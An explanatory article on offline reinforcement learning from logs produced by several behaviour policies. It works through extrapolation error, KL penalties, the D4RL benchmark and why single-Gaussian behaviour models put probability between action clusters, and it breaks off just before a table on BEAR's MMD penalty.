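# Offline reinforcement learning from datasets mixed across several behaviour policies, and why a single Gaussian fails to model them

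## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why are untried actions a danger?

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past decisions to train a program to make sequences of decisions. The record might be a hospital's treatment histories, a fleet's driving logs, or everything a robot has done over several years. The learning algorithm has to produce a good decision rule from this record alone, without trying anything out before the rule goes into use. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

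In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again, often millions of times. This suits a video game but, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out, it suits other settings badly. Robot data are expensive to collect, and no clinic would let a half-trained program treat patients. However, logs often exist already, and they frequently come from several people or programs.

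A learned decision rule is usually meant to do better than the logged decisions, so it must sometimes choose different actions. The data give no direct evidence of what would have happened if those actions had been taken.

### States, actions and values

At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as the angles and speeds of a walking robot's joints. The robot takes an action a (the torque at each motor), receives a number r called the reward, and moves to the next state s'. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

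The aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Most methods rely on estimates of future return. V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is positive when an action has a higher expected return than the policy's own average at that state.

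An actor-critic algorithm trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates Q(s,a). The actor is the policy, and each update moves it towards actions with high estimated values. When actions are continuous, the algorithm cannot check every one to find the best, so the actor learns to produce it.

In the offline setting, both networks train on a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s'). The behaviour policy, β(a|s), is whatever rule or combination of rules chose the logged actions. Its explicit form is usually unknown.

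### How an untried action spoils the critic

A log of single steps does not directly give the return of a new policy. The critic therefore learns by bootstrapping, which means that it uses its own estimate for the next state as part of its training target. For each logged transition the target is

r + γQ(s', a'), with a' drawn from the actor π(·|s').

Training moves Q(s,a) towards this number. The log contains s, a, r and s', but a' comes from the actor. Using the logged next action instead would be safe, but the critic would then estimate the value of the behaviour policy, and we need the value of the actor.

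Suppose that at s' the log contains only gentle steering, and the actor proposes a hard left. The critic is a neural network, so it still returns a value for that action, but training has not corrected that value because the critic's loss covers only the state-action pairs in the log. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The hard left is an out-of-distribution action, one with little or no support in the data at that state.

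Such errors can be too high or too low, but maximisation favours the high ones. If ten actions are all worth exactly zero, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. An actor trained to maximise the critic's output will drift towards the action with the highest estimate, so the value used in the target will be systematically too high.

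Bootstrapping then carries the error backwards. If Q(s',a') is 50 too high and γ = 0.99, the target for the step before is 49.5 too high, even though that step is in the log and its reward is correct. At this discount rate an error takes 69 steps to halve. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the process as an inequality for the version of the algorithm that uses the highest-valued action at s':

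eₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max over a' of E[eₖ₋₁(s',a')].

Here eₖ is the critic's total error after round k, measured against the value of optimal behaviour, and δₖ is the new error from fitting that round's target. The expectation E runs over possible next states. Training keeps δₖ small for logged actions, but nothing keeps it small for untried ones.

Errors can also compound. Suppose a single state always leads back to itself, with reward 1 and γ = 0.99, so repeating the logged action forever is worth 100. Suppose also that the network always values the actor's untried action 10% above the logged one. Each round then replaces the logged action's estimated value Q with 1 + 0.99 × 1.1 × Q. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 56,000 after 100 rounds and keeps growing. Real networks extrapolate less regularly, but the example shows the basic feedback loop, in which a higher value for the logged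 action raises the value of the untried one, which raises the next target.

In online learning, the program can correct an overestimate by trying the action. If the critic overrates the hard left, the actor tries it, the car leaves the road, and the low reward enters the training data. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help online, since they lead the program to explore things it knows little about. Offline, the program can't try the hard left, so it gets no new data to correct the overestimate.

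A new policy will also reach states that are rare in the log, and it may act badly there. Levine and colleagues observe that this hurts only when the policy is in use. During training, the algorithms described here evaluate the critic only at logged states, so untried actions corrupt it, not unfamiliar states.

### What happens in experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard actor-critic algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it offline on three logs. The first held a million steps from an agent with heavy random noise added to its actions for broad coverage. The second held a million steps from a trained expert. The third was recorded while two agents learned side by side from the same data, with only one of them acting in the simulator.

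In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side result is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, yet their performance differed greatly in every trial. When trained on the expert's log, the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic had overrated them.

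Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing with another algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The actual returns were negative, while the critic's estimates were positive and very large. Adding data did not close the gap, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely explanation. The failure can also occur with discrete actions and a simple log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on several Atari games, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves, existing algorithms did worse than the single policy that had produced the data.

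### Staying close to the log

The simplest way to avoid untried actions is to imitate the logged behaviour. Behaviour cloning does this by supervised learning, training a policy to predict the logged action from the state. It maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the logged state-action pairs and needs neither rewards nor a critic. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that it assumes an expert created the data. If the data come from mediocre behaviour, the cloned policy will be mediocre too.

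Even with perfect demonstrations, a small mistake takes the clone into a state that the log does not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Levine and colleagues give the standard result that, for an error rate ε on the training distribution and a task of H steps, the best possible upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. The bound would grow only with Hε if the learner could visit states itself and get correct actions for them.

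Most offline methods sit somewhere between cloning and unrestricted maximisation. Their general form is a constrained objective:

maximise E[Q(s,a)], with s from the log and a from π, subject to D(π, β) ≤ ε.

D is some measure of how much the actor π differs from the behaviour policy β, and ε is now the largest difference allowed. At ε = 0 the actor has to reproduce β, while a very large ε in practice removes the constraint. Many papers use a penalty instead and maximise E[Q(s,a)] − αD(π, β), where a larger α keeps the actor closer to the data.

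*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats two ways of applying the penalty as options within one framework. The penalty can affect only the actor's update, or it can also lower the critic's targets. The second option also penalises actions that lead to later states where the actor would have to depart from the logged behaviour.

Under either approach, the best policy may lie outside the permitted region, and a tighter constraint makes that more likely. The critic can also fail. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the critic's values can diverge even when the actor's update penalises distance from the behaviour policy. It proposes adding a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this.

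### Two directions of KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p || q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], with x drawn from p.

Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence. KL(data || model) is called the forward KL, and KL(model || data) the reverse KL. Suppose drivers at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time, and never go straight on. A model that always turns left has infinite forward KL, because it gives zero probability to right turns, which occur in the data. Its reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69. A model that gives each of the three directions a probability of one third has a forward KL of about 0.41, but its reverse KL is infinite because it gives probability to going straight on, which never occurs in the data. Forward KL therefore penalises a model for missing actions that occur in the data,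 while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to actions that don't.

Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL, KL(β || π), with the actor π as the model. The common penalty KL(π || β) is the reverse KL. Computing it requires log β(a|s) for actions the actor proposes, but the dataset contains only samples from β. Methods that use this penalty therefore usually begin by fitting a behaviour model to approximate β, and any error in that model causes an error in the penalty.

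Authors do not use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL consistently. The meaning of "forward" depends on which distribution an author takes as the reference, and many authors just write "KL". Levine and colleagues use "KL" both for the penalty KL(π || β) and for a fitting step in which the actor is the second argument, so readers have to check the order of the arguments.

### The D4RL benchmark

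Much of the evidence in this field comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulated tasks for comparing methods on the same logs. Its best-known tasks involve the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. To make the "medium" datasets, the team trained a policy online with SAC, stopped early, and recorded a million steps from it. "Medium-replay" holds everything in the training buffer up to when the policy reached that level, between 100,000 and about 200,000 steps depending on the robot. "Expert" data come from an expert policy, and "medium-expert" combines equal amounts of expert and medium data, for two million steps in all. The "random" datasets come from a policy with random initial weights.

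Scores are normalised:

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the reference expert gets 100. On HalfCheetah, the expert's return is 12,135, and a cloned policy with a return of 4,169 scores 35.8.

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although its datasets depend on unmaintained simulator software. The paper's replacement library, also called Minari, includes new locomotion datasets with stronger experts, which achieve 1.34 times D4RL's reference return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 on the new datasets therefore requires a higher return, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

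Fu and colleagues' own results for HalfCheetah show how much an unconstrained algorithm can lose offline.

| HalfCheetah dataset | SAC trained offline | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| random | 30.5 | 2.1 |
| medium | −4.3 | 36.1 |
| medium-replay | −2.4 | 38.4 |
| medium-expert | 1.8 | 35.8 |

Offline SAC barely beats random behaviour when half its data comes from an expert, but on the random dataset it does far better than cloning. This is probably because, as Levine and colleagues explain, a behaviour policy that tries all actions about equally often leaves hardly any action out of distribution, so the critic has evidence about whichever action the actor proposes. The advantage over cloning is much smaller on the other two robots' random datasets (11.3 against 9.8 for Hopper, 4.1 against 1.6 for Walker2d), so broad coverage of actions is not enough to make a good policy.

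## What do the logged actions look like when several policies produced them?

The constrained objective above compares the actor with a single behaviour policy β, but many logs, including D4RL's medium-expert and medium-replay datasets, come from several policies. We can still define one β for such a log by counting how often each action occurs at each state, regardless of which policy chose it. This β can look very different from any of the policies that produced the log.

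### Where mixed logs come from

The most familiar case in research is the replay buffer, where a learning program stores its steps while it trains. The early entries come from a nearly random policy and the late ones from a competent one. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) allows for this by giving every logged trajectory (the sequence of steps in one episode) its own behaviour policy, which may depend on earlier trajectories.

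Datasets collected from human operators can also mix policies. The robomimic datasets for robot arms, released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), include a version with several demonstrators. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) reports that two "worse", two "okay" and two "better" operators each contributed 50 successful trajectories per task. Medical records are similar because different doctors and health centres follow different treatment policies.

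Some logs combine actions from people and programs. For D4RL's "cloned" datasets, in which a simulated hand does jobs such as hammering a nail, Fu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations, then mixed its output half and half with the demonstrations. If a company keeps one log while it replaces its recommendation software, that log will contain actions from several versions. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes mixed logs as common in industry. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls datasets from purely random, medium or expert policies uncommon in practice.

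### The combined behaviour policy

Suppose policy i contributed a share wᵢ of the steps in the log and spent a fraction dᵢ(s) of its own steps in state s. Then wᵢdᵢ(s) is the share of the whole log that consists of policy i being in s. Policy i takes action a there with probability πᵢ(a|s), so its steps with action a at s make up a share wᵢdᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s). To get the probability of a given s, we add these shares over all the policies and divide by the total share of steps at s:

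β(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s).

With continuous states, dᵢ(s) is a density and the formula is otherwise the same.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, use this formula to estimate how well a new policy would perform, using data from several unknown policies. They show that for this purpose one can pool all the steps and treat them as if β had produced them. Their method doesn't require knowing which policy took which step, or how many policies there were.

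The combined policy is a weighted average of the behaviour policies, and the weights change with the state. Suppose policies A and B each contributed 500,000 steps, and A spent 9% of its steps in state s while B spent 1%. The log then has 45,000 steps at s from A and 5,000 from B, so the weights there are 0.9 and 0.1, even though each policy contributed half the log. If A had contributed only a tenth of the data and B the rest, the weights at s would have been equal, because 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9 × 0.01.

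Each policy's share of the whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to its share at any particular state. In a walking task, the robot may fall over within a second or two under a bad policy but keep walking under a better one. Both policies contribute to the states near the start, but the states further on may come almost entirely from the better policy.

### Two policies at one state

In a simple example, the action is a single number, negative for steering left and positive for steering right. At one state, policy A draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, and policy B draws from a Gaussian with mean +0.8 and the same standard deviation. If both visit the state equally often, the logged actions form two narrow clusters with almost nothing between them. Steering straight ahead, at 0, is eight standard deviations from either mean, and only about one logged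 action in a trillion would fall between −0.1 and +0.1.

The law of total variance splits the spread of these actions into two parts:

Var(a|s) = average variance within the policies + variance of the policies' means.

Each policy has a variance of 0.1², so the first part is 0.01. Each mean is 0.8 from the overall mean of 0, so the second part is 0.8² = 0.64, and the total is 0.65. More generally, if A has weight ρ at the state, the second part is ρ(1 − ρ) × 1.6².

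The table applies this to three states. Each policy has the same mean and standard deviation in all three, and the states differ only in how often each policy visits them.

| Weights of A and B | Mean action | Variance within policies | Variance between policies | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.64 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
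| 0 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The variance in the first row is 65 times that in the last, although neither policy is noisier there. A dataset whose spread of actions differs between states is heteroskedastic. Differences in the policies' own noise can also cause this. If A explores at random and B is a steady expert, actions will vary widely in the states that only A visits and very little in those that only B visits.

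You can't determine which kind of spread a state has from the mean and variance alone. A single noisy policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.81 would match the first row exactly, but it would often steer straight ahead, which A and B practically never do. A single Gaussian fitted to the log would be the same in both cases.

### When mixing produces two peaks

Logged actions from two policies can form a single peak. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ has two peaks if and only if their means are more than 2σ apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof of this result, which dates from 1904.

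The proof looks at the point midway between the means. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards outside that range. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the midpoint is more than σ from both, so both curves bend upwards there. By symmetry the sum is flat at that point, which makes it the bottom of a dip with a peak on each side. If the means are closer than 2σ, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the sum has its only peak there. (At exactly 2σ there is still one peak.)

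In the running example, the means are 16 standard deviations apart, far past the threshold. If the policies' mean steering actions were −0.08 and +0.08 instead, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, the means would be only 1.6 standard deviations apart. Mixing would raise the variance from 0.01 to 0.0164, but the distribution would have a single peak at 0, so steering straight ahead would be an ordinary action in the log.

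The combined heights of men and women are a real case of this kind, although textbooks often use them as an example of a distribution with two peaks. In the US survey data that Schilling and colleagues examined, men in their twenties had a mean height of 69.3 inches and a standard deviation of 2.92 inches, and women had a mean of 64.1 inches and a standard deviation of 2.75 inches. The means are 5.2 inches apart, but with those standard deviations they would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks.

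Unequal weights usually increase the separation needed for two peaks. With equal standard deviations and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the means must be at least about 2.7σ apart. Just above the threshold, the dip between the peaks is shallow. Even at a separation of 3σ, the density of an equally weighted mixture is only 36% lower at the midpoint than at the peaks.

When an action has several components, such as the torques at six joints, the logged actions can have more peaks than there are policies. *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) reviews the known results. In one dimension, a mixture of k Gaussians has at most k peaks, but in d dimensions a mixture of just two Gaussians can have as many as d + 1. An extra peak can appear where two elongated clusters cross at an angle. With six joints, two Gaussian policies could in principle produce seven peaks, so counting the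 peaks isn't enough to infer the number of policies.

Finding the peaks in a real log is harder still. When states are continuous, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the log often contains only one action per state. Any estimate of β therefore has to use actions from neighbouring states, and if a policy reacts sharply to small changes in the state, combining these actions can itself create clusters. Small samples can also mislead. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height that shows two peaks, although all the students were men.

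### Successive actions come from the same policy

The combined policy β describes each state separately, but a single policy usually produces a whole logged trajectory. If A chose the current action, A will almost certainly choose the next one. In the running example, suppose A and B visit a run of states equally often and their noise is independent from step to step. Successive logged actions then share only the variance due to which policy is acting. This is 0.64 of the total variance of 0.65, so their correlation is 0.64/0.65, or about 0.98.

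A program that samples from β afresh at each step loses this correlation. Over ten steps in which the state contains no information about which policy is driving, the program will stay on one policy's side for all ten with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that, under a mild condition that always holds when γ is below 1, any policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. This includes a policy that picks A or B at the start of each episode and sticks with it. The counterpart is the combined policy above, except that a step at time t counts as γᵗ of a visit. Since expected return depends only on these visits, the two policies also have the same expected return.

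Their trajectories can still differ. Laroche and colleagues give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, stay and leave, where leaving ends the episode. A policy that stays exactly n times and then leaves always produces episodes of the same length. Its memoryless counterpart leaves with a fixed probability at each step, so its episodes vary in length. They note that this difference can matter for methods that learn from whole trajectories rather than bootstrapping from single steps.

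The theorem also suggests when changing sides does harm. Once a car has moved clearly to the left, it is in states that only A visits, and the exact β will keep it going left. A learned approximation treats neighbouring states similarly, so it may still give turning right a substantial probability, and a few such reversals could take the car to states that neither policy visited. The guarantee assumes that the policy observes the full state, which a robot with a camera usually doesn't.

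*Diffusion Policy* (2023) describes how, in robot imitation, drawing each action independently can make a robot jitter between two valid paths. *IMLE Policy* (2025) argues that any model that captures several modes accurately will face this problem. A common remedy is to predict a block of actions, called an action chunk, and carry out several of them before choosing again. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) applies this idea to learning from logs, but warns that it may work poorly where the robot must react quickly. *SEAM* (2026) notes that successive chunks sampled independently may still follow incompatible strategies. *IMLE Policy* addresses this by generating several candidate plans and choosing the one closest to the previous plan, except at regular intervals, when it chooses at random.

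### Several clusters from a single policy

One policy can also produce several clusters of actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who picks up a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim.

Changing goals have a similar effect. In D4RL's Maze2D task, a single scripted controller moves a ball through a maze, following waypoints to a randomly chosen goal and picking a new goal when it arrives. It therefore turns left at the same junction on some trips and right on others. Fu and colleagues point out that because the controller stores its waypoints, its behaviour is non-Markovian, meaning that the current state alone does not determine the action probabilities.

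The decision-maker may also have known something that the log leaves out. A doctor might give different treatments to two patients with identical records because one looked much sicker. The mixture formula covers this case too if i stands for the hidden circumstance instead of the policy. A learner can safely settle on either grip on the cup, but settling on one treatment may be wrong for half the patients because the right choice depends on a fact the learner can't see.

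*Learning on One Mode* (Wang, Jin and Montana, 2024) models the behaviour policy as a mixture of Gaussians whose weights depend on the state. Each component represents a cluster of actions and need not match any one of the policies that produced the log.

### Two separate difficulties

Cai and colleagues describe two problems with offline learning from mixed datasets. At some states the logged actions have several modes, and a penalty that pulls the actor towards their average can make it choose actions between the modes, where the log has none. The variance of the actions also changes from state to state, so a constraint of fixed strength will be too loose at some states or too tight at others. They illustrate both problems with a log from two policies, one noisy and one precise, that overlap in only part of the state space.

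Either difficulty can occur without the other. If A and B visited every state equally often and always steered at −0.8 and +0.8 respectively, the actions in every state would have two peaks but the same variance, 0.65. If a noisy policy and a precise one never visited the same states, the variance would differ greatly between states, but the actions in each state would have only one peak.

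## Why does a single Gaussian fitted to this data lead to actions nobody took?

Many offline algorithms model the actions at each state with a single Gaussian. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation. This works well if the logged actions form one cluster. If they form two, the Gaussian still has only one peak, which can fall where there are no data. How much this matters depends on whether the Gaussian is the actor or the behaviour model.

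### Why a one-peaked actor can be enough

An actor only has to choose a good action. In a standard Markov decision process, where the policy observes the full state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Kumar and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to learn Q*(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and then take the action with the highest Q* in every state. If steering left and steering right are equally good, an actor that always steers left loses no return. A narrow Gaussian centred on the best action is therefore close to optimal, however many clusters the log contains.

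A behaviour model has to represent which actions have support in the log. If the logged actions at a state form two clusters, a distribution with one peak cannot fit them accurately, whatever the rewards are.

In practice an actor often has to model the logged actions too, because behaviour cloning and most constrained methods pull it towards them. It can therefore make the same mistake as a behaviour model. Training can also fail to find the best action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the critic may have several local maxima at one state, and that a one-peaked actor may settle on one and miss the others.

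### What maximum likelihood does with two clusters

The usual way to fit a behaviour model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the logged actions the highest average log-density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², that average at a given state is

−½ log(2πσ²) − [Var(a) + (mean(a) − μ)²] / 2σ²,

where mean(a) and Var(a) are the mean and variance of the logged actions. Only the squared term depends on μ, and it disappears when μ equals the mean of the data. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero then gives σ² = Var(a). The best fit has the same mean and variance as the data, which statisticians call moment matching. The number of clusters has no effect on the result except through those two numbers.

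In the two-policy example, A steers near −0.8 and B near +0.8. With equal weights, the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 0.65, so its most likely action is to steer straight ahead. The table compares samples from this Gaussian with the logged actions.

| Actions | Share of the log | Share of samples from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 of −0.8 or +0.8 | 99.7% | 36% |
| Between −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.1% | 46% |
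| Below −1.1 or above +1.1 | 0.1% | 17% |

Nearly two thirds of the samples from the fitted Gaussian are actions that A and B almost never took. More data would not help, because the fit would only get closer to N(0, 0.65).

A Gaussian placed on B's cluster alone, N(0.8, 0.01), would produce realistic actions almost every time. But it gives A's actions a density close to zero, which raises its average negative log-likelihood to about 63 nats, compared with 1.2 for the wide Gaussian. Maximum likelihood favours the wide Gaussian because it minimises the forward KL.

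Squared error has a similar effect on a deterministic policy, which outputs one action c per state. The expected squared error is Var(a) + (mean(a) − c)². In the example, this error is 0.65 for steering straight ahead and 1.29 for steering as B does, so training moves the policy to the middle. Cai and colleagues call both losses "mean-seeking".

Unequal weights make the fit less accurate for the minority policy. If A supplies 90% of the actions at the state and B 10%, the fit is N(−0.64, 0.24). At +0.8 the true density is 0.40 but the fitted density is 0.011, about 37 times too low. Only about 1% of the fit's samples fall within 0.3 of +0.8, although 10% of the logged actions do. About 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and +0.5. If B is an expert and A a mediocre policy, the model rarely samples the actions most useful for learning.

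The problem gets worse as the number of action components grows. Most implementations use a diagonal Gaussian, which treats the components as independent. Suppose an action consists of six joint torques, and A sets all six near −0.8 while B sets all six near +0.8. The diagonal fit has mean 0 and variance 0.65 for every torque, so each torque in a sample is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the others. All six signs match in only 2 of the 64 equally likely combinations. About 7 samples in 100,000 are within 0.3 of the same policy's mean on every joint.

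A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would capture the torques' tendency to rise and fall together, so their signs would mostly match in its samples. But its peak would still be midway between the clusters, where there is no data, and the average torque would lie between −0.5 and +0.5 in about 47% of its samples.

### When the behaviour model proposes actions

The effect of a bad fit on learning depends on how the algorithm uses the behaviour model. One use is to generate candidate actions. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as a remedy for extrapolation error, works in three steps:

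1. A generative model fitted to the log produces n candidate actions for the state.
2. A second network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ in each component, in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
3. The critic evaluates the adjusted candidates, and the algorithm takes the highest.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is close to behaviour cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches maximising the critic without restriction.

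Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjustment network. Their method draws N actions from the behaviour model at the next state and uses the best of them in the critic's target:

r + γ E[max of Q(s', a₁), …, Q(s', a_N)].

There is no separate actor, so the policy also acts by drawing N actions from the behaviour model and taking the one with the highest value. At N = 1, the critic learns the value of imitating the behaviour model. With finitely many states and actions, the result provably approaches the best policy that uses only actions to which the model gives positive probability as N grows. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so it rules out no actions in the limit, and a large N amounts to almost unrestricted maximisation.

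BCQ uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that turns random noise into actions, and EMaQ uses a model that generates the action one component at a time. A single Gaussian would be a poor choice for either method, as the two-policy example shows. Five candidates drawn from N(0, 0.65) have a 96% chance of including at least one between −0.5 and +0.5, compared with 0.7% for five drawn from the true behaviour policy.

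A candidate action in the gap does harm only if the critic overrates it. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, steering around it on either side is worth 10, and hitting it is worth −10. The log contains no collisions, so the critic has learnt that actions near −0.8 and +0.8 are worth about 10, but it has no data on the actions between them. A smooth function fitted to those values will often be near 10 in the middle as well. If it rises even slightly above 10 there, maximising over the candidates selects the collision. Bootstrapping then carries an error of about 20 back to the value estimates for earlier steps.

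If steering left is worth 10 and steering right is worth 0, the critic will probably estimate a value of around 5 for steering between them. Steering left then has the highest estimate, so a candidate in the gap does little harm. Such candidates are therefore most dangerous when both clusters contain good actions.

Kumar and colleagues use a small grid to show how such errors spread. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right with occasional random moves. When the target can use any action, large errors at rarely tried actions spread into the well-covered part of the grid. When the critic evaluates only the behaviour policy, less error spreads, but the resulting policy is poor because the behaviour policy goes to the wrong corner. Allowing any action with enough support in the data works better than either. Applying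 this rule requires knowing which actions have support, and in the two-policy example the fitted Gaussian, N(0, 0.65), has its highest density in the middle, where the data contain no actions.

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared their component-by-component model with a VAE on D4RL's locomotion tasks. The two models imitated the data almost equally well, but EMaQ did much worse when its candidates came from the VAE, and its results never improved steadily as N increased. Good imitation scores therefore don't guarantee good candidates, though this is only indirect evidence about Gaussians, since neither model was one. On the medium-expert datasets, even with the component-by-component model, EMaQ gave strong results at small N but tended to get worse as N rose towards 400. Ghasemipour and colleagues think errors in the value estimates may be the reason.

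Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Their measure of the model's error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true behaviour policy give to any set of actions. If this is at most ε in every state, and ε is below ½, the expected maximum over N candidates exceeds the best value among supported actions by at most

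(1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) × r_max / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second factor is 100. Ten candidates from a model with ε = 0.01 could then raise the target by up to 18, and with ε = 0.05 by up to 65. These are worst cases, but they leave room for large errors even when the model is good. In the two-policy example, the distance between the Gaussian fit and the true behaviour policy is about 0.71, so the guarantee doesn't apply at all.

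Lyu and colleagues also considered using the fitted model to check whether an action is out of distribution, but decided against it because the model can itself produce such actions.

### When the behaviour model sets a penalty

The behaviour model can also determine how strongly the algorithm penalises an action. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced a framework called BRAC, short for behaviour regularized actor critic. One version fits a "cloned policy" β̂ to the log by maximum likelihood, then penalises the actor by the reverse KL:

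E[log π(a|s) − log β̂(a|s)], with a drawn from the actor π.

The actor thus incurs a penalty of −log β̂(a|s) for each action it takes. If β̂ is N(0, 0.65), the penalty is 0.70 nats at 0 and 1.20 nats at −0.8 or +0.8. It is therefore 0.49 nats higher for the actions A and B took than for steering straight ahead, which neither did. Under the true behaviour policy, the penalty for steering straight ahead would be about 31 nats higher than for steering like A or B.

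Raising the penalty weight α, a natural response when the actor takes strange actions, makes the problem worse by pushing the actor further into the gap between the clusters. Suppose the critic correctly values the actions at −0.8 and +0.8 one point higher than the action at 0, which is straight ahead. If we ignore the actor's own noise, the objective is higher at either cluster than at 0 as long as α is below about 2. Above that, the objective is higher at 0.

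With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the fitted Gaussian assigns even lower density to the minority policy's actions. Steering at +0.8, as B does, has a log-density 3.5 nats lower than steering straight ahead.

Using the reverse KL doesn't prevent these errors, because maximum likelihood merges the two clusters into one peak before the algorithm computes the penalty. BRAC also has a version that trains a second network to estimate the divergence directly from samples, so it needs no cloned policy.

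Many programs keep actions between −1 and +1 by passing the Gaussian's output through the tanh function, which squashes large values towards those limits. This changes the numbers above. If the two clusters are very tight, the best squashed Gaussian is 1.7 times as dense at −0.8 and +0.8 as at 0, so the penalty no longer favours the middle over the real actions. The fit is still poor, since about 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and +0.5 and its density is highest near −0.98 and +0.98.

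BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues proposed, uses a penalty that needs no densities. It compares a few actions x from the actor with a few actions y that represent the data, by means of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x') − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y').

The kernel k measures how similar two actions are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls as they move apart. If the actor's actions are as similar to the actions in the dataset as those are to each other, the MMD is close to zero.

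Kumar and colleagues wanted a support constraint, which would let the actor favour any well-supported action, however rare in the log. In simulations they found that, with only a few samples, the MMD hardly distinguishes a Gaussian from a uniform distribution over roughly the same range. It therefore mostly penalises actions outside the range, and how often each action occurs has little effect on the penalty. In their experiments, four samples worked slightly better than ten.

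BEAR needs several actions from the data at a state to compute the MMD there, but the log usually has only one, so BEAR samples them from a fitted model. The paper's appendix describes this model as a tanh-squashed Gaussian, although Ghasemipour and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both say BEAR uses a VAE. If the model is a Gaussian, the MMD measures the actor's distance from that Gaussian, including the part that covers the gap.

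We can calculate this for the two-policy example using BEAR's usual kernel, exp(−|x − y|/σ), where σ is 10 or 20. We use σ = 10 and take −0.8 and +0.8 as unsquashed values, because BEAR compares actions before squashing. The table gives the squared MMD for two deterministic actors, with each cluster of actions in the data treated as a single point.

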